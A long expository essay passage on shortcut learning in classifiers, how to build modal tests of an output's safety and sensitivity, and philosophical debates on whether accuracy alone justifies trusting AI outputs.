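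Changing the training data made a bigger difference. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on images with random backgrounds, its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 percentage points across five test sets that showed the same objects on different backgrounds. Shown only the background, it was right about 15 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. But training this way lowered accuracy on the original photographs, where the background is often a useful clue.

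Haynes found that Covid classifiers lost less performance on other datasets if they were first trained on related chest X-rays instead of ordinary photographs. A test that covered parts of the image showed that these classifiers also relied less on regions outside the lungs. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, collecting more data doesn't always help, though less biased data can.

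When one shortcut is removed, a classifier may just rely on another. DeGrave describes an attempt to remove the markers by keeping only the central 75 percent of each X-ray and retraining the networks. The retrained networks did no better on outside data. DeGrave's likely explanation is that the images contained many redundant clues to their source, such as lung size in the frame or image brightness, which the networks could use instead.

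DeGrave later audited academic and commercial skin-disease classifiers. The classifiers used detailed features that dermatologists also use, but they often relied on medically irrelevant ones too, including traces of how the photograph was taken.

The chest-drain results from 2025 and 2026 show that the problem has persisted in newer medical models. Li et al. and Sourget et al. both found models that did much worse on patients without drains. Pedersen et al. measured a small gap, but this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use drains.

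These recent measurements all concern chest X-rays, so they don't show how much the newest general-purpose models rely on backgrounds in everyday photographs. They also mostly compare patients who have drains with patients who don't. To find out whether the drain determined the model's diagnosis for a particular patient, researchers would have to remove the drain from that patient's image, leave the collapsed lung unchanged, and run the model again.

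## What would a modal test of a model have to include?

A modal test examines how a model behaves in situations that could easily have arisen, including ones absent from the data. Removing the drain from one patient's X-ray and running the model again would be one step in such a test. A full test needs many such situations, a correct label for each, and a rule for counting the results.

### Why more held-out data isn't enough

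Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four added marks: a patch in one corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each mark agreed with the animal in 95 percent of the images. The networks correctly classified 99.2 percent of new images from the same source. But when Alavi tested every combination of marks separately, the networks misclassified every image with at least one particular combination.

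If the marks vary independently, all four point to the wrong animal in only about one image in 160,000, so a held-out test of 10,000 images would probably contain no such image. A much larger test would help because the source does contain such images, but it wouldn't help if the marks and the animals always went together, as in the example of the two X-ray archives.

A held-out score is also an average over many outputs, so Model C's 99.5 percent doesn't show for which blurred photographs the background determined the output.

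### The procedure

Suppose a photographer sits beside a pond, photographs the birds there, and runs a model that correctly labels one gull on the water "gull". A modal test of that output could go as follows:

1. Fix the output and the method. The output is "gull", and the method is to accept whatever this version of the model outputs for a sharp photograph, with the same decision threshold.
2. State the setting of use, such as this pond on a spring morning.
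3. Describe how photographs arise there, including what affects which birds come, where they land, and which of them the photographer notices.
4. Build or collect close alternatives.
5. Find the correct label of each one without using the model.
6. Run the model on all of them.
7. Count the errors and the changed outputs.

Before they run the model, the testers should decide which alternatives count as close and how many errors they will accept. Otherwise they could dismiss any alternative the model gets wrong as far-fetched. These choices resemble the domain and tolerance in Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, except that the domain has to match what could easily happen at the pond.

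The third step determines which images to make in the fourth. For the photographer beside the pond, the alternative to this gull is a warbler on the water, but for the researcher who releases birds from a net, it is a warbler in the trees.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong when a second model does the labelling. Alavi used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether edits had preserved the object in a photograph. CLIP accepted 79 to 92 percent of the edits made by one program that painted over the object. It also had the bias under study, with an accuracy of only 78.5 percent for birds on the unusual background. Such a model could label a warbler on water as a gull and so hide the errors that the test should find. It can also hide errors by rejecting valid alternatives, if those are the ones that change the tested model's output.

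### Two measures

To measure safety, take the alternatives that receive the original output and find the share for which it is false:

safety error rate = (same output, and it is false) ÷ (same output).

To measure sensitivity, take the closest alternatives with a different correct label and find the share for which the output changes:

sensitivity rate = (different label and different output) ÷ (different label).

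Strictly, sensitivity concerns only the closest situation with a different label. But several may be about equally close, since any of a dozen warblers could have landed where the gull did, so it makes sense to calculate the share of these situations in which the model's prediction changes.

Suppose the testers draw 400 sharp photographs that the photographer could easily have taken that morning. They show 300 gulls on water, 60 gulls on the bank, 10 warblers on stones in the water and 30 warblers on the bank. The testers also make 50 images with a warbler in the original gull's place, and 50 with the original gull on land. The table compares model A, which uses only the background, with model B, which uses only the bird's shape, and with a program that always outputs "gull":

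| | Model A | Model B | Always "gull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gull" outputs among the 400 photographs | 310 | 360 | 400 |
| Number of those that are false | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Safety error rate | 3.2% | 0% | 10% |
| Sensitivity rate, from 50 warblers in the gull's place | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Share of "gull" outputs when the gull is on land | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows the result of an ordinary background swap. Every image still contains a gull, so the output "gull" can't be false, and the safety error rate is zero for any model that ever gives that output. No image has a different label, so a sensitivity rate can't be calculated. The swap measures adherence, and the program that always outputs "gull" gets a perfect score. The swap is still useful, because A's score of zero gives testers a reason to look for warblers on water.

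Swapping only the bird would also be incomplete. It measures sensitivity but can miss safety errors that involve some other change. For example, if testers only replaced the lungs in images of Covid patients with healthy ones, the detector that labels SARS as Covid would pass. They would need to include SARS patients to find its errors.

Alavi's experiments with birds measure something close to a sensitivity rate. To imitate a faulty edit in the training data, Alavi replaced the bird in some images with one of the other kind but kept the old label. A sensitivity test needs these same images with the labels corrected. Networks trained with varied backgrounds classified 90 percent of them by the bird. When 5 percent of the training edits were faulty in this way, the figure fell to 18 percent.

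### How many alternatives are enough?

If a model gives the original output for 300 independently drawn alternatives, and the output is true in all of them, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most about 1 percent. If the real error rate were 1 percent, the probability of finding no errors in 300 draws would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent.

The bound after n draws without an error is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 draws would lower it to 0.1 percent. With one error in 300 draws, the bound would be about 1.6 percent. Only alternatives that receive the original output count towards n. If the testers draw 300 photographs and the model outputs "gull" for 100 of them, the bound can be no lower than about 3 percent.

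The draws also have to be independent. Three hundred images made by cropping each of ten photographs in thirty ways may contain little more information than the ten photographs, and ten draws without an error give an upper bound of 26 percent on the error rate. Alavi's guarantees therefore use at most one edit per original image. In one audit of 50 edits of each kind, the upper bound on the share of faulty edits was 5.8 percent, which is what 50 draws without an error would give.

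Testing one edit per image only gives information about the average output, though. Testers could try one alternative for each of 300 correct outputs and find no errors, even if one of those outputs was false in half of its alternatives. To assess the output for this photograph of a gull, they need many alternatives to that photograph, each with a different bird or moment.

Even 300 such alternatives can't show that an output is safe on every standard. With a 1 percent threshold for closeness, an error rate below 1 percent is good enough. But on Sosa's or Williamson's standard, a single close error makes the output unsafe, and no finite number of random draws can rule out an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

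Random draws also tend to miss situations that are improbable but differ only slightly from the actual one, such as a mistyped digit in a patient's record. If this happens once in 100,000 entries, there is only a 0.3 percent chance that 300 draws will include it. Testers who judge closeness by the size of the change therefore have to build such cases deliberately. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these cases because they aren't random draws. One error among them can still show that the output is unsafe, but the share of errors mostly reflects which cases the testers chose.

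### Staged photographs

The most direct way to find out what a model outputs for a warbler on a pond is to photograph one and run the model on the photo. The researchers who put surgical ink on people's skin did this kind of staging. Whoever stages a photograph also knows the correct label. But staging is slow, and some changes can't be staged, since nobody can arrange for a patient's lung not to have collapsed.

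Pasting real birds onto real scenes is an easier substitute. Alavi did this with two shortcuts, the background and a photo agency's watermark, and could test every combination of bird, scene and watermark. Networks with standard training correctly classified 98.9 percent of images from the same source as the training data, but only 66.5 percent of images with the combination on which they did worst.

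A modal test should include combinations of changes, because one shortcut can hide another. In a version of the cat and dog experiment with eight marks, changing one mark rarely changed the output, since the other seven still pointed to the original label. A search for marks that changed the output found none in three of five runs. When Alavi instead measured how far the model's score moved, the search found all eight. Testers can use changes in score to choose which features to change together, though a change in score is not itself an error.

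### Edited text

For text, testers can build a *contrast set*, a set of examples edited just enough to change their correct labels. People used to write these edits by hand or from templates, but language models can now produce them in bulk.

Language models don't always make the change. According to *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), they sometimes return the original text, especially in languages such as Hindi and Swahili, and they often produce a new text whose label is ambiguous or the same as before. If 20 of 100 edits meant to change the label don't change it, a perfect classifier will appear to have a sensitivity rate of 80 percent.

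*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) improves such edits by giving the language model several rounds of feedback, for example about a model's confidence. But its goal is to change a classifier's *prediction*. If testers kept only the edits that changed the output, the sensitivity rate would be 100 percent for any classifier, so testers have to select edits by the correct label, without looking at the output.

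Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used a language model to remove suspicious patterns from text while preserving the label. In their main experiment, classifiers had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the relation between the sentences was unchanged. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label, a classifier based on the language model BERT depended on nine, and one based on the similar model RoBERTa depended on six. Both classifiers were trained on the same data, so the correlations alone couldn't show which patterns each one used.

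Even with these checks, some edits may change the label. If 6 percent did, the edits might still be good enough for finding suspicious patterns, but not for a test with a 1 percent threshold, because about 18 of 300 edits would have the wrong label. A perfect classifier would appear to get those 18 wrong, while a classifier that always kept its original output would appear to get them right.

Because the edits preserve the label, they mainly measure adherence, as a background swap does. Before making the edits, however, Ravuru and Srivastava look for real examples that contain the pattern but don't have its usual label. If "never" usually goes with contradiction, they look for pairs of sentences that contain "never" and don't contradict each other. A classifier that outputs "contradiction" for many of these pairs makes the kind of error that matters for safety.

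### Generated images

Image editors can now replace one kind of bird with another when given a written instruction. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) includes an image in which pigeons replace seagulls. Editors such as FLUX.2 and Gemini Image can also change other things in an image, so the paper's method marks the region that should change and requires enough change inside it and very little outside.

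Some unintended changes may be systematic. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided editors rely on correlations in their own training data, because an instruction doesn't specify what causes what. If most warblers in that data appear among leaves, the editor might add leaves when it adds a warbler, and so restore the correlation the testers were trying to break.

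In Alavi's experiments, the editor damaged the object in at most 0.3 percent of cases, but only 14 to 43 percent of the edits that passed the automatic check changed the background from one type to the other. If testers counted all the edits that passed as background swaps, model A would appear to keep its output in more than half of them and would look much less dependent on the background than it is.

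An editor may also work better in one direction than the other. *SafetyPairs* (2025) describes pairs of images that differ in whether they violate a content policy. All the pairs were made by editing a violating image into an acceptable one, because this gave more realistic results than the reverse. Testers could use these pairs to check whether a content filter's "violation" outputs are sensitive, but they would need other images to test its "acceptable" outputs.

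Edited medical images are especially hard to check. For *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), two readers reviewed edited X-rays for 240 requests without knowing which method had produced each image. An edit counted as valid only if it produced a usable image, made the requested change, changed nothing else and had no serious visual defects. The paper acknowledges that even an edit that meets all four conditions may not match what would have happened in the patient's body.

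*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) reports a blind test in which a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated the realism of 70 generated healthy mammograms and 30 real ones. Both kinds often received middling scores, perhaps partly because the source images were poor. The researchers chose not to compare a classifier's outputs on matched pairs of original and edited images because they thought this would reveal little about what the classifier had learned. If a hospital has an X-ray or mammogram taken before the patient became ill, that image may be better than a generated one.

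### Data from new sites

X-rays from another hospital are real and usually come with labels, but they may not separate the spurious feature from the disease. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular tests on new sources of data have this fault. The spurious correlations don't change in a way that harms the models, so a good score doesn't show that a model avoids them.

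In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. They ranked popular models by how little the models relied on five known shortcuts, and then by performance on each of several datasets. They compared the rankings using a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking based on held-out questions from the original dataset scored 0.70. Of the rankings based on five new datasets, three scored higher, but the other two scored only 0.25 and 0.09. One likely reason is that the datasets share shortcuts, since models trained on the new ones relied on several of the same shortcuts as models trained on the original.

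The average score at a new site can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a different hospital system. Models that did better on familiar data also did better on the new X-rays overall, but they tended to do worse than the other models on a subset of 55,000.

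The researchers searched for a subset with this pattern, so finding one is less surprising than it sounds. However, random subsets didn't show the pattern, and the researchers confirmed it with models they hadn't used in the search. The pattern suggests that some of the models' improvement on familiar data came from shortcuts, but it doesn't show which patients' diagnoses depended on them.

A new site may also be too different from the setting where the model is used. If a hospital could not easily receive patients or use a machine like those at the new site, the model's errors on the new site's X-rays don't make its diagnoses at the hospital unsafe. Those X-rays can still provide real examples in which a suspected shortcut points to the wrong label, and the hospital can then check whether similar cases could easily occur in its own practice.

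### Why attribution is not enough

An attribution method needs only the original input, so it is much less work than building alternatives. But Vandenburgh's tiny model, which reports x by outputting 1 if z = x + 0.3xy is more than 0.5, shows why it can't replace them. The model has only four possible inputs, so we can carry out the whole modal test:

| x (the correct label) | y (irrelevant) | z | Output |
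|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When x = y = 1, the output is 1. Two inputs receive this output, and it is correct for both, so the safety error rate is zero. Changing x to 0 always changes the output, so the sensitivity rate is 100 percent. Yet an attribution method would give y some of the credit for z. Shapley values, for instance, average what each variable adds to z over every order of adding the variables. Starting from x = y = 0, they assign 1.15 to x and 0.15 to y.

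A small change to the example gives two models with the same attributions and different modal properties. Let z = x + 0.3y. When x and y are both 1, z is again 1.3, of which x contributes 1 and y contributes 0.3. A model that outputs 1 whenever z is more than 0.5 is always right. A model with a threshold of 0.2 also outputs 1 when x is 0 and y is 1, because z is then 0.3. Its correct output for x = y = 1 is therefore unsafe if x could easily have been 0. Both models have the same attributions because these measure only how much each input contributes to z.

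Vandenburgh concludes that attribution may provide only defeasible evidence of a problem, which further facts can overturn. Other ways of detecting shortcuts without building alternatives also have weaknesses. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, combines more than 20 detection methods. These sometimes give conflicting results, and the toolkit's developers found that using several gave more stable evidence than using one. If many methods identify the same feature, testers have good reason to vary it, but they still have to run the model to find out whether its output would be wrong.

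### Features nobody thought to vary

If a model makes no errors on a test, that result covers only the features that differ among the alternatives tested. In the cat and dog experiment with eight marks, Alavi trained networks on images in which four of the marks no longer predicted the animal. These networks were 100 percent accurate when only those four marks pointed to the wrong animal, so they would have got a perfect score on a test that varied nothing else. When only marks from the other four pointed to the wrong animal, their average accuracy was 47.3 percent, about 42 points lower than for networks with standard training. The networks had stopped using the marks that Alavi varied in training and relied more on the rest.

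Automatic searches can suggest features that people might overlook, but they overlook some too. Two such searches, one by Alavi and one by Ravuru and Srivastava (UNMASK), looked for shortcuts in the same large collection of sentence pairs, using classifiers based on BERT. Words shared by the two sentences and negations such as "never" are both well-known shortcuts in that collection. Ravuru and Srivastava's search found both. Alavi's search, which started from the classifier's mistakes, confirmed neither and mostly found differences in style, such as sentence complexity.

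Drawing some of the alternatives at random from the setting where the model will be used reduces this problem, because the draws will also vary in ways nobody has listed. Four hundred photographs from the pond, for example, would differ in the light, the reeds and the dirt on the lens. Rare combinations would still be missing, so testers would have to build those separately, and they can only build the ones they think of.

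### When an unfamiliar feature is a real signal

Testers may also make the opposite mistake and treat a feature as spurious because they don't recognise it. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, starts from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Machine-learning researchers say a network has a Clever Hans problem when it uses features that stop working outside its training and test data. In Boge's *Actually Smart Hans* problem, the network's features do work on new data, but people lack the concepts to understand them.

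Boge illustrates the possibility with particle physics. Researchers trained a network on simulated collisions to detect a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson from basic measurements, such as a particle's momentum. Physicists normally combine these measurements into more informative quantities, such as the mass of a decayed particle. Also giving the network those quantities improved its performance only modestly, which suggests that it had already extracted much of the same information. Physicists could recognise this because they knew which quantities to look for. In a less familiar field, a network might learn an equally useful quantity that nobody has described.

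Suppose a Covid classifier responds to a faint texture in the lungs that radiologists can't see. A tester who assumes the texture is an artefact might remove it from a Covid patient's X-ray, keep the label "Covid-19", and count an error when the classifier outputs "no Covid-19". But if Covid-19 nearly always causes the texture, a Covid patient without it may be a remote possibility, and the edited X-ray may look more like a healthy person's.

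Testers would do better to use real patients whose labels come from laboratory tests, since radiologists who can't see the texture may mislabel the images. They could look for people with the texture but not Covid-19, and check whether it fades as patients recover. A chest drain is easy to recognise, but it can remain in place after the lung has re-expanded. The unfamiliar texture might follow the disease much more closely, in which case the classifier's outputs could be both safe and sensitive.

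The testers could reach that verdict without knowing what the texture is. But until they know, they will struggle to work out what else might produce it, such as another infection or a new type of X-ray machine, and so which further alternatives to include in the test.

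## If a model is accurate, why should safety matter as well?

A modal test takes a lot of work. If a classifier is already right about 99 percent of a hospital's patients, the managers could reasonably ask what they would gain from one.

### The case for accuracy alone

*Computational reliabilism* is the leading philosophical defence of relying on accurate models without knowing how they work. Durán and Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), adapting Goldman's reliabilism. They argued that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán defines a person as justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced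 it.

The definition doesn't mention which features the algorithm uses. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, and Grote and colleagues list four kinds: formal checks and benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, a record of past use, and expert judgement. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, allows occasional misclassifications as long as the algorithm is reliable overall.

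Durán and Jongsma also doubt that looking inside a black-box classifier would help. Someone might use a second program to draw a heatmap of what the classifier responds to. But to trust the heatmap, they need a reason to think the second program represents the classifier correctly, and that program may be just as opaque.

Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, replied to them with another defence of reliabilism. Vandenburgh summarises Mishra as holding that evidence that a model uses the wrong features is a problem only if those features make it unreliable in practice.

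A reliabilist can still reject many models that use shortcuts. The Covid classifiers did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, so a reliabilist has good reason not to use them there. The disagreement is about models that rely on a spurious feature but stay accurate where people use them, such as model A on the collection with the 99.9 percent correlation.

For that collection, model A is the better choice on accuracy, because it makes only about 10 mistakes in every 10,000 photographs. Model B, which uses only the bird's shape, makes about 500 if a tenth of the photographs are blurred, as before. If these were diagnoses, a hospital that chose B because most of its correct outputs are safe would give a wrong diagnosis to about 490 more patients in every 10,000, and it is hard to see how the hospital could justify that to them.

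Computational reliabilism also has a weakness. Grote and colleagues point out that a record of use and expert judgement are good evidence only in a field with settled standards, and that new models can disrupt those standards. For example, if doctors have started to defer to a model, their agreement with it is no longer independent evidence that it is right.

### Trusting an output without checking it

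Vandenburgh's argument for requiring more than accuracy has three premises:

1. To trust a model is to treat its output as sufficient for belief, so that one stops inquiring and acts on it.
2. It is appropriate to do this only if one is in a position to know that the output is true.
3. Knowledge requires safety.

It follows that a model with unsafe outputs doesn't deserve this kind of trust, however accurate it is.

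The second premise comes from a popular view in epistemology that knowledge is the norm of belief, meaning that people should believe only what they know. Vandenburgh supports it with the Blue Bus case, in which the company's share of the buses isn't enough for a court to stop looking for witnesses or to punish the company. He also thinks we shouldn't trust a person who tells the truth 90 percent of the time and deliberately makes things up the other 10 percent.

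But people often act reasonably on probabilities. A doctor may start treating a dangerous infection before the laboratory confirms it, because a high probability of infection is enough reason to treat it.

An example in one of Pritchard's footnotes makes the premise more plausible. If somebody tore up your lottery ticket just because it was very unlikely to win, you would be appalled and would say they didn't know it was a losing ticket.

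A defender of accuracy could explain this reaction without mentioning knowledge. A one-in-a-million chance of winning a million pounds is worth about a pound, so tearing up the ticket is a waste. But a ticket that lost according to the newspaper is worth just as much if a possible misprint leaves a one-in-a-million chance that it won, and few people would mind if somebody threw that ticket away. The difference suggests that we care about knowledge as well as probability, although someone who cares only about money should treat the two tickets alike.

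Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that a hospital should stop using an accurate but unsafe model. Vandenburgh himself distinguishes between relying fully on an output and treating it as one factor in a decision. A doctor could use the Covid classifier to decide which patients to test first, and rely on a laboratory test for the diagnosis.

### A parachute that nearly fails

Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion by considering trust. He argues that trusting an object mostly consists of relying on it for some outcome, and that this is appropriate only if the outcome could not easily fail to occur. The parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but nearly fails on every jump doesn't meet this standard. Pritchard says skydivers carry a second parachute so that they could not easily be left without a working one, not because the first often fails.

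This example is less decisive than it looks, because a 1 percent failure rate is already terrible for a parachute. Someone who made 100 jumps would have a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. If the second parachute also failed 1 percent of the time, independently of the first, the chance of both failing on a given jump would be one in 10,000. A skydiver who cared only about probability would therefore want a second parachute too.

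It would be fairer to compare two batches of parachutes that both work 99 percent of the time. In the first batch, every parachute nearly fails on every jump. In the second, 99 out of 100 always work and one always fails, but nobody can tell which. A skydiver who takes a parachute at random for a single jump has a 1 percent chance that it fails with either batch, and it isn't obvious that they should prefer the second.

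We have a reason to prefer the less fragile parachute for later jumps. A parachute that nearly fails in good weather may often fail in damp or cold weather, so its record is weaker evidence of how it will perform next winter. Fragility would then matter because it is evidence that the success rate could change, and a defender of accuracy can accept that.

Pritchard thinks that generative AI is like the fragile parachute. He accepts that it is reliable, meaning that its outputs are very probably accurate. But it also *hallucinates*, presenting false information as fact, sometimes with references to sources that don't exist. Human experts make mistakes too, but they are normally trying to be accurate. Generative AI has no concern for truth, which Pritchard calls "epistemic indifference", a phrase he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon. Training makes accurate answers the default, but he concludes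 that because of this indifference the system will easily give false answers as well.

### Could this particular answer have been false?

The fact that a system sometimes errs in surprising ways doesn't by itself show that a particular output could easily have been false. The system's indifference to truth isn't enough to justify that conclusion either. A thermometer has no concern for truth, and a good one gives safe readings. Pritchard himself says that generative AI is more like a thermometer than a liar.

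False answers to other questions aren't enough either, because their relevance depends on how we describe the user's method. Pritchard gives no error rates, so suppose that an assistant answers 10,000 questions and 200 of the answers are false. If the method is to accept whatever the assistant outputs, the error rate is 2 percent, which is above the 1 percent threshold used for the gulls. But suppose 1,000 of the questions asked for legal references, and 180 of the false answers were to these questions:

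| Method | False answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 200 of 10,000 | 2% |
| Accept answers to requests for legal references | 180 of 1,000 | 18% |
| Accept answers to all other questions | 20 of 9,000 | 0.2% |

Someone who follows the third method could have safe beliefs by this standard. The restriction is fair because users can see what they have asked, just as anyone can see that a photograph is sharp. Pritchard's argument is strongest when false answers are scattered so that nobody can tell which questions are risky, because users then have no such restriction to apply.

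He could also reply that closeness depends on how little would have to change, not on error rates. Perhaps a slightly different wording of the question would have produced a false answer. We can test this, for example by asking the same question in 100 different ways. It may be true of some answers and not others, so it doesn't support a conclusion about generative AI as a whole.

A narrower description of the method can also make a model look worse. Suppose a classifier detects nearly all small pneumothoraces in patients with chest drains but does no better than guessing in patients without them. Most people who have a chest X-ray don't have a pneumothorax, so the classifier's "no pneumothorax" outputs could still be mostly correct across a hospital. Their hospital-wide accuracy would mislead a doctor who used the classifier to rule out a small pneumothorax in a breathless patient without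 a drain.

Pritchard doesn't deny that people can learn things with the help of generative AI. Someone who checks an answer against an independent source is using a different method, which can be safe. But checking takes time, so users who have to check everything lose much of the benefit of an accurate system.

### Errors that people would not make

An oncologist thinks a cancer patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and a medical AI gives the opposite answer. The oncologist has been right in 950 out of 1,000 cases and the AI in 990. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) uses this example to question whether the more accurate source always provides the better justification.

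Even if only the error rates matter, the AI is about 84 percent likely to be right when it disagrees with the oncologist, not 99 percent, assuming the two make errors independently. The AI is right and the oncologist wrong in 4.95 percent of all cases, and the reverse is true in 0.95 percent. This still favours the AI, but it leaves plenty of room for other evidence about the patient to change the conclusion.

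Rathkopf and Heinrichs are more interested in what the errors are like. They describe the philosopher Paul Humphreys's example of a man called Roger who is nearly always right about pictures of cubes, but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that such a mistake would make us doubt whether Roger's other beliefs about cubes were well justified.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error *strange* if it results from a change in the input that people can't notice or would consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the right answer would find the output radically wrong. In a famous case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, and a model classified it as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. Unaltered photographs can cause strange errors too. When we judge a human expert, we know roughly what kinds of mistakes people make. We don't have that background knowledge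 about a model, so Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that its error rate can't fully measure how well the model justifies a belief.

They don't conclude that we should choose less accurate models. They consider a rule that would allow only models whose errors stay below some limit of strangeness, but see two problems with it. Nobody could be certain from a finite number of tests that a model will never exceed the limit, and the rule would probably exclude some accurate models in favour of less accurate ones. In their example, the AI makes 10 errors for every 50 the oncologist makes, so it would do more harm overall only if its errors were, on average, more than five times as harmful.

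Vandenburgh replies that strange errors aren't unique to machine learning. Mistaking a façade for a barn would seem strange to someone thinking about what each is made of. In his view, the likelihood of encountering such errors is what matters.

Many errors from shortcuts aren't strange by this definition. When model A labels a warbler "gull" because of the water, people would consider the water irrelevant, but they wouldn't find the label radically wrong. Such errors are also predictable once someone knows which feature the model uses. If the oncologist knew that the AI relied on an irrelevant detail, and that this patient's record was unusual in that respect, they would have a good reason to discount its answer.

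### Knowledge that could easily have been false

If people can know things without having safe beliefs, Vandenburgh's third premise is false, and Pritchard's argument about knowledge fails too. Several philosophers have proposed examples of such knowledge.

Vandenburgh tells a version of a case by Juan Comesaña. Andy is planning a party at his house and doesn't want John to come. Judy is inviting the guests, and Andy has asked her to let him know if she tells John the location, so that he can move the party. John introduces himself to Judy as Jack, and she tells him that the party is at Andy's house. John seems to know where the party will be. But he nearly gave his real name, and if he had, Andy would have moved the party and John's belief would have been false.

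Christoph Kelp and Tomas Bogardus use clocks instead. In Kelp's example, a lazy enemy sets a clock to 8:22 whenever somebody is about to read it, unless the time really is 8:22. Someone looks at the clock at 8:22, when it is working normally, and seems to know the time. In Bogardus's example, an atomic clock works perfectly, but a nearby radioactive isotope could have decayed and stopped it.

One way to defend safety is to describe the method as "read a working clock", so that the situations in which the enemy interferes are no longer relevant. But this makes it harder to explain why the driver among the façades doesn't know, since we could equally describe the driver's method as "look at a real barn". Someone could also defend the Covid classifier by including the correlation between shoulder position and disease in its method.

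In his paper on causal safety, Vandenburgh replies by replacing ordinary safety with his causal version, which ignores errors that are neither likely nor actual. People rarely move parties after announcing the location. Andy nearly moved this one, but that hardly changes how often it happens, so John's belief is causally safe. The same reasoning applies to the clocks.

Vandenburgh also considers a more persistent enemy, who leaves the clock alone only at 8:22, and even then only one time in a hundred. To say that the person still knows the time, he has to base the probability of tampering on other clocks in the area, not this one. That seems too generous, because if a hospital's own X-ray machine produced misleading images 99 percent of the time, its doctors couldn't rely on the good record of machines elsewhere.

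The examples are a serious problem for ordinary safety, but they don't help defend the Covid classifier. Judy told John the location because the party was going to be there, and the clock showed 8:22 because it was 8:22. An output based only on shoulder position has no such connection with the patient's lungs. The examples are more useful for defending model B against the objection that a speck of dust might have landed on the lens. B's output could perhaps easily have been wrong, but it was right because of the bird.

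### Do people want safe beliefs?

Suppose a classifier correctly outputs "cancer" for a patient's scan. The patient wants a classifier that would have output "no cancer" if there had been no cancer. The patient doesn't want the output to be true in all the close situations as well, because they hope it is false even in the actual one.

In *Beware of Safety*, Piller uses a similar example to argue that safe beliefs serve no epistemic interest. A man looks at his watch, sees that it is ten to nine, and realises he will be late for his own wedding. He badly wants to know the time, but he doesn't want it to be ten to nine, either actually or in close situations. Piller compares wanting the truth to wanting comfortable shoes. We want shoes that fit our feet, not feet that fit a particular pair of shoes. Likewise, we want beliefs that fit the world, whereas safety starts with a belief and requires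 the world to fit it.

Piller thinks that philosophers have confused having a safe belief with being safe *from error*, which is a property of the believer. People are safe from error if they are sensitive to the relevant distinctions, so that they would not easily be wrong whatever the facts were. This usually requires meeting both of Nozick's conditions, sensitivity and adherence. Model A fails this test as well, since it can't distinguish a gull from a warbler on the same water. So if Piller is right, A is still flawed, but the explanation of the flaw is different.

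The argument also seems to overlook people who can see an output but not the correct label. Suppose 100 people in every million have a disease, and a test is right about 99 percent of those who have it and 99 percent of those who don't. The test is very sensitive to whether someone has the disease. But if a million people take it, 99 ill people and 9,999 healthy people will test positive, so fewer than 1 percent of the positive results will be correct. Someone who tests positive, even if they hope the result is false, needs to know how easily it could be false, which is a question about safety.

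### Do these conditions fit statistical practice?

Grote and colleagues, citing Conor Mayo-Wilson, raise a more general doubt about whether modal conditions are compatible with good statistical practice. Part of the difficulty is that one can deduce an insensitive belief from a sensitive one. Mayo-Wilson has argued that naive use of classical statistical tests leads to similar problems.

Suppose testers want to know whether a model's score depends on the marker in an X-ray and on the position of the patient's shoulders. They estimate the two effects independently and divide each estimate by its standard error, which gives 2.0 for the marker and 0 for the shoulders. When they test the marker alone at the usual 5 percent level, they find an effect, because 2.0 is more than 1.96. To test the hypothesis that neither feature has an effect, they add the squares of the two numbers. The total is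 4.0, which is less than the 5.99 needed to reject that hypothesis. So the testers have significant evidence that the marker affects the score, but not that *the marker or the shoulders* do, although the second claim follows from the first.

This is a reason not to treat one significant result as knowledge, but it isn't an objection to modal conditions in particular, because ordinary statistical tests, which don't use such conditions, have the same problem.

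Georgi Gardiner and a co-author connect safety and sensitivity with the philosopher Deborah Mayo's theory of *severe testing*, on which a hypothesis is severely tested if it passes a test that would probably have found an error if there were one. In the example of the two X-ray archives, a held-out test is not a severe test of whether a model detects Covid-19, because a model that detected only which archive an X-ray came from would pass it too. Running a model on 300 independent alternatives without an error is a severe test of the claim that its error rate is below 1 percent, because a higher rate would very probably have produced an error.

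### What a decision-maker would lose

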